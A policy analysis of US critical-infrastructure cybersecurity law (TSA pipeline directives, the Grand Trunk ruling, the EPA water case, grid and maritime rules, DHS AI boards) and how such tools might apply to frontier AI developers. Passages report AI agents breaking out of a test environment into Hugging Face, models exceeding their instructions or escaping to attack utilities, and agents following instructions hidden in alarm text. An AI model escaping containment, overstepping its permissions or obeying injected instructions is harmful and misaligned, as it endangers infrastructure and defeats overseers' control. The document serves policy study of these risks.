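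TSA held technical meetings with operators and issued the performance-based version on July 21, 2022, a year after the original. Like CISA's former chemical program, the new version relied on performance standards, and it had a similar drawback because officials had to judge 100 different plans. TSA (2026) acknowledges that companies often had to revise and resubmit their early documents several times because they were confused about the requirements and how much detail the agency wanted.

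Even after the rewrite, Denbow objected to the repeated use of emergency orders. Each new version can add requirements, and companies have little formal say in them. Gas utilities plan their spending over several years and must justify it to state regulators, which is difficult when the federal rules expire every 12 months. She asked Congress to set time limits on the power without abolishing it.

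She also worried that a government collection of pipeline security plans would be very useful to an attacker. Hackers had already broken into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments, and by her account they were inside for several days before the agency noticed.

### How many companies, and at what cost

The directives cover few companies but most of the industry's volume. The United States has more than 2,200 pipeline operators, but TSA concentrates on the top 100, which carry 85 percent of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids.

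TSA estimates that the protective directive and its remaining voluntary visits together take companies 80,231 hours a year, at a cost of about $7.6 million. The voluntary visits account for only 231 of those hours. The other 80,000 come to 800 hours for each operator:

| Task | Hours per operator per year |
|---|---|
| Updating the implementation plan | 400 |
| Updating the incident response plan | 80 |
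| Preparing the assessment plan and yearly report | 160 |
| Keeping records for inspectors | 160 |

This is roughly $75,000 per company each year, but it covers only paperwork. New equipment, network changes and extra security staff can cost far more. For comparison, TSA estimated that its whole proposed program would cost freight railroads about $100 million a year.

TSA's own costs are low. It expects to spend about $1.2 million a year reviewing the plans and inspecting 100 operators, with two inspectors spending 24 hours each on every inspection.

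### The railroads' challenge in court

In October 2022, TSA used the same power to issue a directive for railroads, much like the performance-based pipeline version, and has renewed it every year since, at least through 2025. Ian Jefferies, the head of the Association of American Railroads, told the 2024 hearing that his group knew of no rail emergency that would have justified TSA's orders.

Two railroads owned by the Canadian company CN took that objection to court. On August 21, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, rejected all of their claims in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. The railroads made four arguments:

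1. A constant threat of cyberattack is not an emergency, so TSA should have given public notice and taken comments.
2. TSA should have weighed the costs of the directives against their benefits.
3. Congress never gave TSA power to regulate railroads' cybersecurity.
4. The directives were arbitrary, because TSA had not tailored them to the threat or explained why it skipped the usual steps.

The railroads' most important argument was that an emergency is sudden and unforeseen, like a fire or flood. Judge Kirsch, writing for the court, agreed that this had "intuitive appeal" but started from the statute's text, under which the emergency procedure applies when TSA determines that it must act immediately to protect transportation security. That test does not require the danger to be new or brief.

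He then pointed to other long emergencies. The one the president declared after September 11 was still in force, and one about Iran dated from 1979. It also mattered to the court that TSA kept revising its directives in light of new intelligence about Russia, China and others, and that the Board had repeatedly ratified them. Courts traditionally defer to the executive branch on national security, and the judges saw no reason to make an exception. TSA had also given them classified material, but they relied only on the directives.

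The court rejected the other arguments more briefly. The statute's requirement to consider costs mentions regulations but not security directives. TSA's responsibility for "all modes of transportation" includes railroads, and several other provisions let it oversee railroad security. The directives applied only to higher-risk railroads and those the military depends on, so the court did not consider them too broad.

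The court's reading of the statute on emergencies is sound, but it lets TSA call almost anything an emergency. If a threat lasts for years, TSA has time to take comments while a temporary order is in force. The judges seem to have recognized this, since they wrote that directives were probably not the right way to run an elaborate compliance program permanently. They were reassured by TSA's plan to replace the directives with an ordinary rule, which they expected soon.

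The court found no public record that the Board had ratified the May 2025 rail directive, but presumed that it had because neither side said otherwise.

### The proposed rule and the latest renewals

TSA took the first formal step toward a permanent rule in late 2022 and published a proposal in November 2024, three and a half years after the Colonial attack. The proposal would make most of the directives' requirements permanent for pipelines and railroads. Companies had until February 2025 to comment, and TSA had taken no further formal step when *Grand Trunk* was decided that August.

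The gas and rail groups welcomed the move to ordinary rulemaking but disliked parts of the proposal. Denbow objected to new requirements on corporate governance, suppliers and staff training, which she found confusing and too prescriptive. Jefferies said reporting within 24 hours would pull staff away from responding to an attack that might still be under way, and preferred the 72-hour deadline Congress had chosen for CIRCIA. He also objected to the citizenship requirement for coordinators, because two large railroads are headquartered in Canada and employ Canadians in senior cybersecurity jobs.

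Meanwhile, TSA kept renewing the directives. Its public list shows new versions of both, 2021-01E and 2021-02F, dated May 3, 2025. On the usual yearly schedule, they would have come up for renewal around May 2026, though TSA does not seem to have publicized a 2026 version. TSA clearly intended to continue, because in *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026), published on January 2, it asked the White House budget office to approve the protective directive's paperwork for another three years. The request suggests that TSA did not expect to finish its permanent rule soon.

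It is hard to know whether pipelines have become safer, because TSA's evidence is mostly about compliance. TSA had finished its initial inspections of pipeline operators by May 2024, and by January 2026 every designated operator had approved plans for implementation and for testing its defenses. Gorman and Lorincz told Congress that the emergency powers had "significantly mitigated threats", but they gave no figures on successful attacks, time lost to attacks or weaknesses that companies had fixed.

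The yearly test reports may contain better evidence, but TSA treats them as sensitive security information and does not publish them. A long run without another shutdown like Colonial's would prove little, because such shutdowns were also rare before 2021. Some companies probably have better defenses than they would have had without the directives, since they now have to separate their networks and test the result. No one outside the government and the companies knows how much difference this has made.

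### Writing the same directive for a frontier AI developer

Most of a TSA directive would be easy to rewrite for frontier AI. A first order, modeled on the reporting directive, might look like this:

| Part of the directive | Pipeline version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators that TSA has told are critical | Developers that the responsible agency has told are critical |
| Duration | One year | One year |
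| Contact | A coordinator available at all hours | The same, with someone on call who can stop a model |
| Reports | Cybersecurity incidents, to CISA within 24 hours | The same, plus harm that the developer's models do to others |
| Review | Compare practices with TSA's guidelines | Compare practices with a chosen set of AI guidelines |
| Legal authority | 49 U.S.C. 114(d), (f), (l) and (m) | None |

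TSA could not use its emergency procedure to issue directives to an AI laboratory. Its administrator must first determine that immediate action will protect transportation security, and an AI laboratory is not a mode of transportation. No other statute appears to give an agency a similar emergency power over AI companies, and DHS's role as lead agency for the information technology sector does not include one.

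A court would probably want much clearer language from Congress before letting TSA regulate any company whose product might damage the transportation system, since that power would reach almost every software company in the country. A lawyer could still argue for it, because TSA must develop plans for dealing with threats to transportation security, and an AI model that can shut down pipelines is such a threat. The emergency provision also does not expressly limit directives to transportation companies. The Seventh Circuit read TSA's powers generously, but the railroads in that case were plainly part of the transportation system. The EPA relied on a less ambitious theory when it tried to require cybersecurity checks of water systems, and its attempt still failed.

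TSA can already respond to AI threats by regulating the likely victims. In its 2025 notice, DHS cited hackers' experiments with AI-developed malware among the reasons for keeping the pipeline directives. If an AI model were attacking pipelines, TSA could order operators to disconnect vulnerable equipment or block certain traffic within hours. It could presumably also forbid them to let AI agents operate pumps and valves. These orders would go to the pipeline companies, and the model's developer could keep it running.

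### What would transfer if Congress supplied the power

If Congress gave an agency the same emergency power to protect the public from dangerous AI models, choosing which companies to cover would be simple, and naming coordinators would be quick and cheap. Requiring coordinators to be U.S. citizens could cause trouble, as it did for the Canadian-owned railroads, because the people who understand a model best may not be Americans.

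TSA's approach to incident reports would improve on the proposed CIRCIA rule. TSA's definition covers events that a company is still evaluating, so OpenAI might have had to report the late June 2026 alert about its package server within a day, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff could have said that they never regarded the activity as a possible incident. Like the CIRCIA proposal, TSA's definition covers only systems that the reporting company runs or maintains, so Congress or the agency would have to add harm to other people's systems.

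Segmentation is probably the protective requirement that transfers best to AI developers. Just as a pipeline company has to keep an intruder in its office network from reaching the pumps, a developer would have to keep an agent in a test environment from reaching the rest of the company or the internet. OpenAI's package server shows how one shared machine can defeat that separation. Access controls would protect model weights and limit which passwords an agent can use. Monitoring would have to cover the agents' actions as well as outside intruders.

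Patching requirements would only partly carry over to AI. A developer can patch its servers, but a small update usually cannot remove a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. The developer may have to retrain the model or restrict its use, without being sure that either has worked. A performance standard could require the developer to show that a dangerous behavior has become rare, but the agency would need a reliable way to measure how often it occurs.

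The main difficulty with approving plans in general would be measurement. TSA had worked with pipeline companies for nearly 20 years before the Colonial attack, and it still wrote a protective directive that it had to replace within a year. An agency new to AI would probably make worse mistakes. It would have fewer plans to review, but each would deal with problems that experts do not yet know how to solve.

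The timing of TSA's directives suggests how much an agency could sensibly order at each stage of an emergency. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026. An agency as fast as TSA would have issued its first order on August 9, more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. At that point, the agency could reasonably have required companies to name contacts, report incidents promptly and preserve logs. Detailed rules for test environments would have been largely guesswork and would have risked errors like those TSA made in July 2021.

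The *Grand Trunk* decision suggests that if Congress copied TSA's wording, the agency could renew its orders for years. Developers might still do better in court than the railroads did. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so under a similar review provision they could go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the Seventh. The Seventh Circuit also deferred to intelligence about foreign adversaries. If the risk were a malfunctioning model, much of the evidence would come from the developers, so a court might be less inclined to defer to the agency's reading of it.

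Congress would have to set higher fines than TSA's and decide whether the agency could order a model shut down. Neither pipeline directive orders a company to cease operating, and Colonial itself decided to halt its pipeline. TSA's emergency provision does not specify what a directive may contain, so it might allow a shutdown order, but the *Grand Trunk* court had no reason to consider that. If a developer's model were inside a water utility's controls, a close copy of the pipeline directives would give the agency a contact and a report within 24 hours. The agency could be sure of getting the model switched off only if it had an express power to stop operations.

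## Sector agencies with and without regulatory power: the EPA water case

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the lead agency for the water sector, told states they had to check the cybersecurity of their water systems. It withdrew the instruction seven months later, after three states and two water associations challenged it in court. The EPA had relied on a new reading of old inspection rules, whereas TSA had an emergency power that plainly covered pipelines.

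### What the law asks of a lead agency

Section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code lists what a sector risk management agency must do for its sector:

- help owners and operators find and reduce risks, and recommend security measures;
- assess the sector's risks and rank them;
- act as the sector's day-to-day contact in government and chair its council of officials;
- help information about threats reach the people who need it;
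- support the response to incidents;
- help plan and practice for emergencies.

The section tells each agency to do this using its expertise and its "authorities under applicable law". An agency may therefore use any compulsory power it already has over its sector for these purposes, but the section does not give such power to an agency that lacks it. For example, DHS leads the commercial facilities sector, which includes shopping malls and stadiums, but that role does not let it order a mall to hire guards.

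Lead agencies often struggle even to learn what is happening in their sectors. In 2023, officials told government auditors that companies did not have to take part and that the agencies had little or no money set aside for the work, according to the Congressional Research Service. The auditors found that the EPA was the only lead agency with procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked, so it was probably among the more diligent agencies when it concluded that voluntary measures were not enough.

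### The memorandum on sanitary surveys

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the EPA sets national rules for drinking water, and nearly every state enforces them. State officials inspect each public water system every three to five years in what the rules call a sanitary survey. They review eight subjects, including the water source, treatment, storage, and pumps and their controls. If they find a significant deficiency, such as a cracked storage tank, the state can make the system's owner fix it.

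In a memorandum of March 3, 2023, the EPA interpreted these rules to cover cybersecurity. The rules require states to judge whether a system's equipment and operation are adequate for producing safe water. Many water systems now use computers, known as operational technology, to run their pumps and chemical dosing, and an intruder who took over those computers could contaminate the water. The EPA concluded that a survey was incomplete if it ignored the computers' security.

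States could evaluate cybersecurity during the survey, rely on an assessment by the water system or an outside expert, or use an equivalent state program. If they found a significant deficiency, they had to make the system correct it. The country has about 150,000 public water systems, most of them small, and the EPA was trying to reach them without a new statute or even a new regulation.

### The challenge in court

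On April 17, 2023, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit to review the memorandum, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. In their petition, the states objected to "new and burdensome cybersecurity infrastructure mandates" (quoted in Mitchell, 2023, *Three states sue to block EPA from applying new cyber requirements*). The American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association joined the case on the states' side.

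Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023) summarizes the arguments in the challengers' briefs, and *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes their complaint about procedure.

An agency may explain what an existing rule means without first asking for public comment, but it may not create a new duty that way. The EPA called its memorandum an interpretation, while the states said it changed what they had to do and that the EPA should have taken comments before issuing it. The consequences of ignoring the memorandum support the states' argument, since a state that did so could have lost control of its drinking water program and put federal funding at risk.

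**Authority.** Congress had already addressed cybersecurity in drinking water in a 2018 law, which requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and to certify to the EPA that they have done so. The challengers argued that Congress left smaller systems out because they could not afford such requirements, and that it wanted the EPA to help those systems rather than regulate them.

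The states said the EPA had not acknowledged that it was changing its policy. They also said it had overlooked that state inspectors lack the expertise to judge cybersecurity and that a survey every three to five years is too infrequent to catch new threats.

The water associations worried that state public records laws would expose the surveys' findings, which an attacker could use to identify a system's weaknesses.

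On July 12, 2023, the court suspended the memorandum while the case continued. It never ruled on whether the memorandum was lawful, because the EPA withdrew it on October 11. Fox (2023), the EPA official in charge of water, attributed the decision to the litigation in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, but still encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily.

The challengers probably had the better case, mainly because of the 2018 law. Congress wrote that law specifically about water systems' computers and limited it to larger systems, so a court would hesitate to find a broader duty in general words about equipment. The EPA's reading of "equipment" is reasonable by itself, since a modern pump is of little use without its controller. The challengers' procedural argument was also strong, because if every state already had this duty, it is odd that the EPA had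 not enforced it before.

The practical objections were weaker, because the memorandum let outside experts do the assessments and an infrequent check is better than none. They were still awkward for the EPA, because sanitary surveys were designed to find problems such as cracked tanks and contaminated wells, not vulnerabilities to hackers. The American Water Works Association wanted strong cybersecurity measures but said that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job" (AWWA, 2023).

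A proper rulemaking would have fixed only the lack of public comment. The EPA would still have had to persuade a court that Congress had authorized the rule.

### What the EPA can still order

The EPA kept the power to enforce the 2018 law. In May 2024 it announced that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law's basic requirements. Some had not changed default passwords. But the law mostly requires systems to assess their risks and plan for emergencies. It does not set minimum security standards or place any duty on their suppliers.

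An older provision of the Safe Drinking Water Act might apply to an AI developer. Section 1431 lets the EPA act when a contaminant is likely to enter a public water system, or when someone threatens an intentional attack on one. The danger to people's health must be "imminent and substantial", and state and local authorities must not have done enough to protect them. The EPA can then issue any orders needed to protect public health, or ask a court for an injunction. These orders can go to companies that do not supply water. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld one against a foam manufacturer over contaminated groundwater near its plant.

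If a developer's model broke into a water utility and started changing its chemical doses, the EPA could plausibly order the developer to stop the model. Disobeying the order would carry a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. Nobody seems to have tested this theory. The developer would argue that the utility could end the danger by disconnecting its computers and running the plant by hand. A court might agree, unless the utility could no longer do that or the model was moving from one utility to the next.

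This power is much narrower than TSA's power over pipelines. The EPA could not use it to demand security standards or regular reports from AI developers, and it would not apply if the model only read the utility's files. It would also come late, because the EPA can use it only once drinking water is in danger.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

In June 2024, eight months after the EPA withdrew its memorandum, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made it harder for agencies to defend new readings of old laws. The case concerned a rule that made the owners of herring boats pay for the federal observers on board. The statute let the government place observers on boats but did not clearly require the owners to pay for them.

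For 40 years, courts had handled such cases under the *Chevron* doctrine. If a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable, the court had to accept that reading, even if it thought another was better. *Loper Bright* overruled this doctrine, so a court must now decide for itself what the statute means. It can treat the agency's view as useful evidence, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has held it since.

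An agency that applies an old statute to AI will usually fail that last test, because the technology is new and the agency's reading will be too. It can still win if it convinces the judges that its reading is the best one, since a merely reasonable reading is no longer enough.

*Loper Bright* would not have settled every part of the water case. The EPA was interpreting its own regulations, and agencies still get some deference when they do that, under a separate doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019 but did not abolish. But the argument that Congress had never authorized cybersecurity surveys was about the statute, and a court would now owe the EPA no deference on that point.

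The decision matters much less when Congress has clearly given an agency discretion. A statute can still authorize an agency to set "appropriate" or "reasonable" requirements, and the court then ensures that the agency stays within those limits. A year after *Loper Bright*, TSA won *Grand Trunk* because the Seventh Circuit read the statute and agreed that it covered railroads.

*Loper Bright* also limits agencies that want to regulate less. If the best reading of a safety law covers an AI system, an administration that dislikes regulation cannot count on a court to accept a narrower reading. The administration could still decline to enforce the law.

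### Mandatory standards for the power grid

Congress has given the electricity sector's regulator authority over cybersecurity. A blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section authorizes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and expressly includes "cybersecurity protection" in its definition of a reliability standard.

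The Department of Energy is the sector's lead agency, but it neither writes nor enforces these standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts them with the industry, whose members vote on the drafts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator, then approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself.

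NERC and six regional organizations inspect companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. FERC can also enforce the standards directly. In 2025 the maximum penalty was about $1.58 million per violation per day. Actual penalties are usually far below that, but in 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

This arrangement puts people who understand the equipment in charge of the details, while FERC can still require them to address a problem. It also gives the industry considerable influence over its own rules, and the process is slow. FERC ordered a standard on supplier security in July 2016, and utilities did not have to comply until October 2020. If FERC ordered a standard on AI agents today and the process took as long, the standard would take effect in early 2031. The Secretary of Energy can act much faster by issuing emergency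 orders to grid operators.

The American Water Works Association has since supported a bill to create a similar standards organization for the water sector. The bill, which Congress does not appear to have passed, would give the sector mandatory cybersecurity rules with the clear statutory basis that the EPA's memorandum lacked.

### The Coast Guard's maritime rule

The Coast Guard did much of what the EPA had hoped to do through the states, but it acted alone and had a firmer legal basis. The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 already required ports and ships to have security plans, and Congress amended it in 2018 to require that the plans address cybersecurity risks. The Coast Guard proposed detailed rules in February 2024, took public comments, and published the final version in January 2025.

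The rule covers U.S.-flagged vessels, port facilities and offshore facilities that must have a security plan under the 2002 law. Since July 16, 2025, their operators have had to report serious cyber incidents without delay. Operators had until January 2026 to train staff. By July 2027 they must appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems, and submit a cybersecurity plan to the Coast Guard for approval.

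| | EPA memorandum | Grid standards | Coast Guard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for covering cybersecurity | General words about equipment and operation | Statute names "cybersecurity protection" | Statute requires security plans to address it |
| Who had to comply | States, and water systems through them | Users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Vessels and facilities with security plans |
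| Who wrote the requirements | EPA | NERC, with FERC's approval | Coast Guard |
| Who enforced them | States, under EPA supervision | NERC, its regional organizations and FERC | Coast Guard |
| Maximum penalty | Varied by state | About $1.58 million per violation per day (2025) | $25,000 a day, up to $50,000 for a continuing violation, before inflation |

The Coast Guard's fines are small for a large port operator, but the agency can also suspend a facility's operations, which would usually cost the operator much more.

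Voluntary cooperation can continue under regulation of this kind. The Congressional Research Service found that oil and gas companies had been most active in partnerships in heavily regulated parts of the industry, such as offshore drilling. It found no comparable partnerships onshore, where there is less regulation. A company may be more willing to help write a voluntary standard when a regulator could impose one that is worse for it.

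### An AI agent in a grid control room

Sector regulators can impose conditions on how companies in their sectors use AI. FERC and NERC can decide what a utility must do before it connects an AI model to its control systems, and the Coast Guard can do the same for a port. They don't need special authority over AI, because they can treat a model like any other software that could damage what they protect.

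Take a company that runs high-voltage transmission lines across several states. It wants an AI agent to read alarms in its main control room and open or close circuit breakers. A frontier developer hosts the model and would connect to the control room over the internet. Under NERC's existing standards, the grid operator would have to do roughly the following:

1. **Classify the system.** A large control center falls in the category with the strictest requirements.
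2. **Assess the supplier.** Before buying, the operator must follow a written plan for managing suppliers' risks. The plan must cover how it will ask the developer to disclose security flaws and incidents.
3. **Restrict the connection.** The operator must keep its critical systems behind a protected boundary, allow only connections that it can justify, and block everything else.
4. **Be able to cut the agent off.** The operator must be able to see when a supplier is connected remotely and disconnect it.
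5. **Keep people in the control room.** Certified human operators must staff the positions that run the grid in real time, so the agent could probably assist them but not replace them.
6. **Report incidents.** The operator has one hour to report a serious cyber incident once it has identified one.

Some of these standards fit an AI agent badly. An employee who needs access to critical systems must complete training and pass a check of seven years of criminal records, neither of which means much for a model. Some requirements for remote access, such as multifactor authentication, apply to access by "a person". They might not cover an agent that connects on its own, because its connection could count as system-to-system communication.

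The standards also deal mainly with who can connect, and much less with what an authorized system does once connected. An attacker might hide instructions in the text of an alarm, and an AI agent might follow them through a connection that the operator had approved. No NERC standard appears to require operators to test for this. An operator could limit the agent to recommending actions and have a human carry them out, and FERC could order NERC to make that mandatory.

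The developer's legal position would be very different from the operator's.

| Situation | Grid operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent connects | Must assess the supplier and control access | No duty under the standards, though it may have to accept contract terms to make the sale |
| The agent opens the wrong breaker | Must restore safe operation, and report the event if it qualifies as a cyber incident | Need not report it or hand over its logs, unless the contract says so |
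| The developer finds the same fault in its own tests | Can act only once it learns of the fault | Need not tell the operator, unless the contract says so |
| The developer refuses to fix the fault | Must still meet the standards, even if that means disconnecting the agent | May keep selling the model to others |

Section 215 applies to users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, not to companies that only sell them software. NERC's standard on suppliers does not dictate contract terms or hold the utility responsible if the supplier breaks them. A developer with very large data centers might have duties as a user of the grid, but those would concern its electricity demand.

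Utilities can still influence developers through contracts. If every large utility insisted on prompt notice of faults, a developer that wanted their business would have to provide it. But utilities are a small market for a frontier developer, which could choose to forgo their business. Contracts also don't help when the agent does not belong to the utility. If a model broke in from outside, the grid standards would require the utility to defend itself and report the intrusion, but would impose no requirements on the model's developer.

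### Banking law reaches some suppliers

Banks are partly an exception. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators regulate and examine certain services that outside companies perform for a bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. These services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and "similar functions". A developer whose model processed a bank's transactions could well be covered.

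The law requires a supplier of covered services to tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a computer security incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more. A grid operator would have to negotiate for a similar promise from its suppliers.

Bank regulators could therefore ask a developer for evidence that its model performs these services safely. They could not easily use the law to inspect an unreleased model or the developer's work for hospitals, because the law covers only what the developer does for banks. But the law shows that Congress can extend a sector regulator's power to suppliers without creating a new agency. Congress could similarly amend section 215 to let FERC examine AI services that control the grid.

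### The 2024 assessments of AI risk

Lead agencies need to know how their sectors use AI before they can regulate it or even advise on it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave them and the regulators of critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors, including how it could make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The agencies were to send their assessments to DHS and repeat them at least once a year.

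In January 2024 the White House announced that nine agencies had submitted assessments, including the departments of Defense, Transportation, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services. DHS drew on the assessments for the AI guidelines it published that April.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2024 that all the assessments described how companies might use AI, but most did not fully identify the risks. None properly measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so the agencies had no sound basis for deciding which risks to address first. The auditors attributed much of the problem to DHS's instructions, which the department agreed to improve.

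Agencies had only ninety days, and nobody had good data on how often AI systems fail in power plants or hospitals. A more serious limitation was that the order covered the use of AI within each sector, so an agency could complete its assessment without considering a model that escaped from a developer and attacked the sector from outside.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and with it the requirement to repeat the assessments every year. An agency can still assess AI risk under its general duties in section 665d, which does not mention AI.

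### The councils that closed in 2025 and their replacement

Agencies without regulatory power get most of their information by talking to companies. For nearly 20 years, they did much of this through two councils in each sector, one of officials and one of company representatives. The councils could meet in private because the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) exempted them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings.

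DHS ended CIPAC on March 13, 2025, under a presidential order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. The companies' councils could continue because they had always organized themselves, but they could no longer rely on confidentiality when they met with officials as a group. A utility might reasonably decide not to describe an unrepaired weakness in a meeting that might have to be public.

The replacement came almost 16 months later. On July 1, 2026, DHS published a notice creating the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience—Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI, which is summarized in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). It has four types of council:

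- councils for the designated sectors;
- cross-sector councils for emerging threats;
- councils for particular industries;
- regional councils.

The new framework is also exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, CyberScoop reported. Its meetings are closed to the public, but CISA must post their agendas, according to AFCEA. The exemption does not protect the councils' records from freedom of information requests, according to a CyberScoop commentary. A separate 2002 law protects some information that companies voluntarily give DHS about weaknesses and incidents.

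For AI, the cross-sector councils may be the most useful addition. If several industries had trouble with the same model, their representatives could discuss it in one confidential meeting, perhaps with the developer present. But the framework is advisory, and a developer can decline an invitation or attend and say nothing. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the framework provides recommendations to DHS through CISA and has an initial term of two years, which the Secretary can extend.

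Companies also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives them some liability protection when they share technical information about cyber threats. It will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A developer could use the law to share signs that hackers were trying to steal its model weights. It is less clear that the law would protect a developer that reported its own model's misbehavior.

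### Senator Warner's bill on sector plans

On June 10, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to bring the government's plans for each sector up to date. Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-22, had called for new plans every two years, but Warner's office said that some had not changed in more than a decade. Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* describes the main provisions of the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act:

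- CISA and the lead agencies would have one year from enactment to update the plans for all 16 sectors.
- CISA would reassess the plans every two years and issue revised versions.
- Congress would receive each plan within 30 days of its completion.
- The plans would have to cover threats such as AI-enabled hacking and deepfakes.

The bill could affect who has legal duties, although it would not give any agency power over a company. CISA's incident reporting proposal relies on the old sector plans, so if a new information technology plan named frontier developers, it would be harder for them to argue that they belong to no sector.

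The AI threats that Nextgov/FCW lists involve people using AI to attack or deceive others. An agency could still include loss of control in its plan, since the list seems to be a minimum. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026.

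## The DHS AI Safety and Security Board and the advisory bodies after it

Besides advising companies, the government has asked AI developers for advice. In April 2024 DHS created the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which lasted less than a year. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet. In late 2026 the White House addressed many of the same issues with a voluntary accord and a task force. None of these arrangements has included the power to issue orders to developers.

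### What Executive Order 14110 set up

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, his main order on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. It called for the sector risk assessments and directed DHS to create an advisory committee of AI experts from companies, universities and government.

The order also planned for mandatory requirements, not only advice. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, DHS had 180 days to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide, into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. White House officials and the agencies then had 240 days to take steps toward making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. DHS published its guidelines in April 2024, but the second deadline fell in late December, about four weeks before Biden left office, and no binding rule seems to have resulted. Any rule would have covered companies that run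 infrastructure, not the developers that sell them AI.

DHS set out the Board's terms in a 2024 Federal Register notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board*. The notice cites the executive order and section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the Secretary create advisory committees and exempt them from the usual open-meeting rules. The Secretary used that exemption, chaired the Board without a vote, and could appoint up to 35 members and dismiss them at will. The Board's duties were "solely advisory in nature".

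The Board's main subject was the risk to infrastructure from "its use" of AI. That description fits a power company installing a faulty AI controller much better than a model escaping from a laboratory and attacking that company. DHS's public announcement was somewhat broader, since it also promised recommendations on preparing for AI-related disruptions to critical services.

### Who sat on the Board

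DHS named 22 members to the board on April 26, 2024, in a press release that appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024).

| Background | Members from |
|---|---|
| AI, software, cloud and chip companies (10) | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Other companies (3) | Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman, Occidental Petroleum |
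| Government (3) | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the White House science adviser |
| Civil rights and civil liberties groups (3) | Center for Democracy and Technology, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| Research and AI evaluation (3) | Brookings Institution, Humane Intelligence, Stanford University |

Thirteen of the 22 members ran companies, but few of those companies were the kind the Board was supposed to protect. No electric utility, water utility, bank or hospital had a seat. Seattle's mayor came closest, since the city owns its power and water utilities. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported a complaint that no member represented open-source AI. Meta, then the best-known American company publishing its model weights, had no seat.

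The Board first met in early May 2024. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas described the meeting the next day at a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. He said members had told him that civil rights were part of safety, and he expected the Board to help harmonize AI guidelines across countries. DHS planned further meetings every quarter. It did not have to announce them or publish minutes, and it is unclear how many took place.

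### The Roles and Responsibilities Framework

The Board's one main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS and the Board published on November 14, 2024, as Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarizes. DHS wrote it because the Board had found a need for clear guidance along the whole AI supply chain, according to Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It addresses five groups:

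1. cloud and computing providers;
2. AI developers;
3. owners and operators of critical infrastructure;
4. civil society, including universities and consumer groups;
5. the public sector.

The recommendations cover five areas, from securing the computers that run AI to monitoring how systems perform in use. DHS asked AI developers to build security into their products from the start, evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and test for bias, failures and vulnerabilities. It also asked them to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. It asked cloud providers to watch for suspicious activity and offer clear ways to report it, and infrastructure owners to monitor their AI systems and share the results with developers.

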